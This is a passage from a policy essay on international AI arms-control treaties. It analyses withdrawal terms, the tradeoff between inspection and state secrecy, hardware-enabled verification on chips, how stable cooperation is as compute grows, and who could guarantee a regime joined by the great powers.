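The penalties in Scher and colleagues' draft would make a member think carefully before giving notice, but they also make a secret reserve of chips more valuable. Suppose a government sees a one-in-five chance that it will want to leave some day. A hidden stock would then be worth 10 to it, because it would have had to surrender everything else, and it would lose 10 if inspectors found the stock. Hiding chips pays unless inspectors have at least a one-in-six chance of finding them. If departing states could keep their declared chips, the hidden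 ones might add only 1, and a chance of about one in fifty would be enough to deter the government. (The numbers are invented.)

The notice year creates a commitment problem. A state that announced its departure would grow weaker as it gave up its clusters, while the others had a year to prepare an attack. If it then refused to hand over its chips, the others might take this as evidence that it was about to build superintelligence. A government that feared this would do better to restart without warning, so the procedure would work best for states leaving for harmless reasons.

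It would also work better against small states than large ones. Nobody could take chips from the United States or China by force without risking nuclear war, and the Council that has to approve the arrangements acts by consensus. So a great power that left would probably keep its clusters, while a country such as Norway or Kenya would lose them.

Finke's milder terms preserve each member's right to change its mind, which he thinks makes members less likely to cheat. He concedes that a fixed end date lets developers who are confident that members won't renew the treaty use its last years to prepare. Companies and governments that want the limits to lapse would also know when to press for it. Finke suggests that members might have to extend the limits to cover preparation, which would make the limits harder to enforce.

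His treaty limits the size of training runs but not the number of chips, so after five years members could have many chips to prepare with. A fixed date would at least limit what a member could gain by cheating late in the term.

Members could avoid a sudden jump by raising the limit in steps, as Finke envisages once the conditions for relaxing it are met. Suppose the limit is 10²⁴ operations and developers are ready to run 10²⁷ on the day it disappears. If members raised the limit tenfold each year, it would reach 10²⁷ after three years, with inspectors still in place and a chance to stop after each step. This would suit a treaty that had achieved its purpose, but it would not help if the treaty broke up in a quarrel, which is the more dangerous case.

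The default when members cannot agree also matters. Under Finke's plan, a member eager to race could refuse every proposed condition for five years, then refuse the extension, and so end the limits without breaking them. If the old limits continued until members agreed on new ones, refusing to negotiate would gain it nothing. To escape them, it would have to withdraw openly and explain why.

Finke would drop the withdrawal clause altogether if no outside state could develop advanced AI. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state ordinarily cannot leave a treaty that has no exit clause, unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. That rule might make a government hesitate, but it could not stop a nuclear power that believed its survival was at stake. The 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons has a narrower, untested rule that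 a member's withdrawal does not take effect while that member is in an armed conflict, which is when it would be most tempted to arm.

The Paris climate agreement offers some evidence that a large member can leave a treaty without the others following. The United States left it, rejoined and then gave notice to leave again, and Finke records no other member that has used the exit clause. This is weaker evidence for an AI regime, because a country has much less to fear from a neighbour's emissions than from a neighbour's superintelligence.

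### How much can inspectors see?

If strict exit terms encourage members to hide chips, stricter inspection is the obvious response, but it may make an agreement impossible. Rivals in an arms race could both save resources by agreeing to the same balance at a lower level of arms, yet few ever do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue that the main obstacle is monitoring, which has to reveal enough about a state's arms to show that it is complying, but not so much that it endangers the state's security. If no level of monitoring does both, the rivals will arm even though each would prefer an agreement.

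In Gan's example, an agreement is worth 1.5 to each member, and inspectors need about a 32 per cent chance of catching a breakout to deter it. Suppose that satellites alone would catch 10 per cent of breakouts, and each side would lose secrets worth 0.1. Inspectors who lived at the data centres and counted chips would catch 35 per cent, with a loss of 0.6. If they could also read the code, they would catch 60 per cent, with a loss of 1.7. Only the second method would deter a breakout with a loss smaller than the agreement's value. But a government that feared air strikes might put the loss from that method at 1.6, and then no method would work, even if neither side intended to cheat.

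Coe and Vaynman's main model allows only one state to arm, but they show in an appendix that the results hold when both can. The information used for monitoring can reveal a state's other capabilities or its targets, according to *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, the Belfer Center's announcement of a seminar by Vaynman.

Scher and colleagues try to limit how much members must reveal. Members could carry out no more than 20 surprise inspections a year in any one country. Both the inspected country and the one requesting the inspection would have to accept the inspectors, who could report only information relevant to the treaty. Yet under the draft, the technical body would also pass everything it learns to the United States and China. Smaller members would therefore reveal their secrets to two great powers and receive much less in return, and those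 powers would still know the secrets after the regime ended.

### Rules built into the chips

AI chips with built-in verification might let members check more while revealing less. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes an AI chip sealed in a tamper-resistant case with a small extra processor, which observes what the chip does and can sign statements about it. A government could prove that a cluster had stayed below the training limit without showing anyone its code or data.

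Rivals would have to trust the processor first. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each of two blocs could supply one, and the device would lock itself if the two disagreed. They guess that this might raise the extra cost from about 5 per cent of the chip's price to 10 per cent. Inspectors would also test a random sample of finished chips. If they tested one in a thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one of a thousand tampered chips. Older chips would soon be a small share of the total, but they would remain a problem because, as Scher and colleagues point out, the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips.

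Members could use such chips only to monitor each other, or could also use them to enforce the limits by blocking forbidden computations. Aarne and Petrie compare the two with a simple model. Continued cooperation is worth 1 to each side, winning an AI race is worth W, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If the chance of catastrophe in a race is c, and the side that cheats first wins with probability p, cheating is the better choice when W(1 − c)p is greater than 1. With W at 1.5 and c at 10 per cent, p must be above about 74 per cent.

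With monitoring alone, a side that detected cheating could lift its own limits at once, so the cheater's chance of winning would be close to 50 per cent and cheating would be worth only about 0.68. With enforced rules, a state that had secretly found a way to unlock its chips would face a rival whose chips were still locked. If that raised the cheater's chance to 85 per cent, cheating would be worth 1.15. Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement based on monitoring would probably be more stable. They acknowledge that a government would probably rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe. If losing were worth 0.3, a 68 per cent chance of winning would be enough to make cheating worthwhile, so both kinds of agreement would be somewhat weaker than in the model.

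The model describes a member deciding whether to cheat on a working agreement. If the agreement ended for another reason, such as a war over Taiwan, enforced rules would have an important advantage over monitoring alone. With only monitoring, every member would immediately have a large stock of unrestricted chips, and Aarne and Petrie warn that the resulting race could be extremely fast. Enforced rules could stay in place because changing them would require several states' signatures. A state could gradually escape them by making new chips without the processor, but the others would have time to respond.

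The designers would have to decide what the chips did if members stopped signing new rules. Aarne and Petrie discuss several possibilities.

| When members stop agreeing, the chips | Benefit | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| **Lock** | Nobody can race with them | Ordinary services stop, and any member whose signature is needed can threaten this |
| **Keep the last agreed rules** | The limits outlive the treaty | The rules become outdated as algorithms improve |
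| **Fall back to a short list of permitted uses** | Approved models keep running but large training runs do not | Probably too difficult for the first versions |

Aarne and Petrie suggest that rules could expire after, say, three months unless a majority of the approving states extended them. If the United States and China were the only approvers, a majority would mean both of them, so either could shut down every chip by refusing an extension. If one signature were enough, either could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. A third approver would help, but two of the three could then combine against the other.

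These locks would be safer than the "mutual killswitches" that Scher and colleagues mention as an optional barrier to withdrawal. A killswitch would let each great power shut off the other's clusters, giving an advantage to whichever acted first. A lock that stopped everyone's chips at once would give no such advantage, unless one state had already found a way around it. That exception is serious, because that state could refuse to sign and leave all its rivals without working chips.

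### The cost of lasting longer

Members can also make failure less likely by making the agreement more valuable to them. Gan considers a treaty under which the follower does as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors check that it does. If the agreement broke down, the follower would return to its weaker safety programme. Over a 36-month pause, matching the leader's research reduces the chance of catastrophe from 2.3 per cent to 1.6 per cent.

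Gan applies the same proportional cut to the game's assumed risk, lowering it from 10 per cent to 6.8 per cent. Each country's payoff from cooperating then rises from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes slightly less tempting and monitoring slightly more worthwhile, so the countries need a response window of only 5.44 months instead of 6.89, and cooperation can last until month 25.5 instead of 18.9. The gain disappears if checking the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by more than about 27 per cent. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend cooperation further, to month 31.8, and chips with built-in verification might eventually help reduce that cost.

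But chips keep accumulating in the meantime. At Gan's rate of growth, the stock is about nine times its original size at month 18.9, 19 times at month 25.5 and 39 times at month 31.8. A measure that extends the agreement by a year therefore leaves the members with more chips to race with if the agreement later fails. Shared safety research is a partial exception, because researchers would remember what they had learned, which might make a later race less deadly. Gan's game leaves this benefit out.

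Stopping the growth of computing power would address the problem more directly. In Gan's model, the response window would then stay the same length. Scher and colleagues considered going further by dismantling existing chips and the factories that make them. They think a country that broke out might then need a decade or more to build what it required. They decided against this because they wanted people to keep using today's AI and wanted a proposal governments might accept. Their proposal relies instead on verification and enforcement, the parts of a regime most likely to be gone when it fails.

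### Spreading the assets

A joint project could at least spread its chips among its members. In the earlier example, the host country ended up with 105 units of computing power and its partner with 5. If five members instead divided the project's 100 units equally and kept 5 units each of their own, every member would have 25. A member that captured a neighbour's 20 pooled units would have 45, less than twice as many as each of the other three members. Under Gan's assumption about research speed, its research would be only about a third faster than theirs, an advantage that would hardly justify a war.

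This would reduce the reward for seizing chips but make a breakout easier, because every member would have a working data centre on its own soil. It would also require the leading country to give up most of its lead on the first day. Scher and colleagues mention placing important AI infrastructure in third countries instead, where others could confiscate or destroy it if its owner left the treaty. But a weak host would tempt both great powers to seize the infrastructure before the other did. Alternatively, the United States and China could each house some of the other's chips as hostages, like the islands of kin in Posen's account. That would work only while each side valued its chips abroad more than the chips it could seize at home.

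### Who could guarantee the great powers?

Walter found that outside guarantors help the parties to a civil war disarm, but a regime that included the United States and China would have no stronger outsider to guarantee it. The great powers could still protect smaller members, as the United States protected South Korea and Japan when North Korea left the NPT. Similar protection might keep many smaller states out of an AI race, although it would also divide the former members into two camps.

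The states that control the chip supply might have some influence over the great powers. Aarne and Petrie suggest arranging production so that no state or bloc could make advanced chips alone, and requiring a collective signature from smaller states to change the chips' rules. If the stock of chips doubled every six months, a great power that lost its supply would have half as many chips as its rival after six months and a quarter as many after a year. That penalty is real but slow compared with a response window of six months. China might also doubt that the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would treat both sides alike, since all four depend heavily on the United States for their security.

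Without a guarantor, the rivals would have to give each other guarantees. Aarne and Petrie distinguish two kinds of promise. In one, a leading state promises never to use AI to threaten others' sovereignty, for example by refusing to build anything that would defeat their nuclear weapons. The leading state would like this option because it could keep its lead. But checking for weapons nobody has yet thought of might require monitoring its entire research system, and by the time such a weapon appeared, the weaker state might have too little power left to object.

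The weaker state would therefore prefer a promise to preserve the balance of power, and would want it early. Aarne and Petrie's most useful suggestion here is that the leader could share its models through the controlled chips. The weaker state could run them privately, the leader could not take them back, and nobody could copy them onto ordinary machines. This kind of concession could have prevented the war between the majority and the minority in the earlier example, because the recipient would keep it whatever the other side later decided. If the regime then collapsed, the weaker state would still have fewer chips, but it would not have to start by building its own model.
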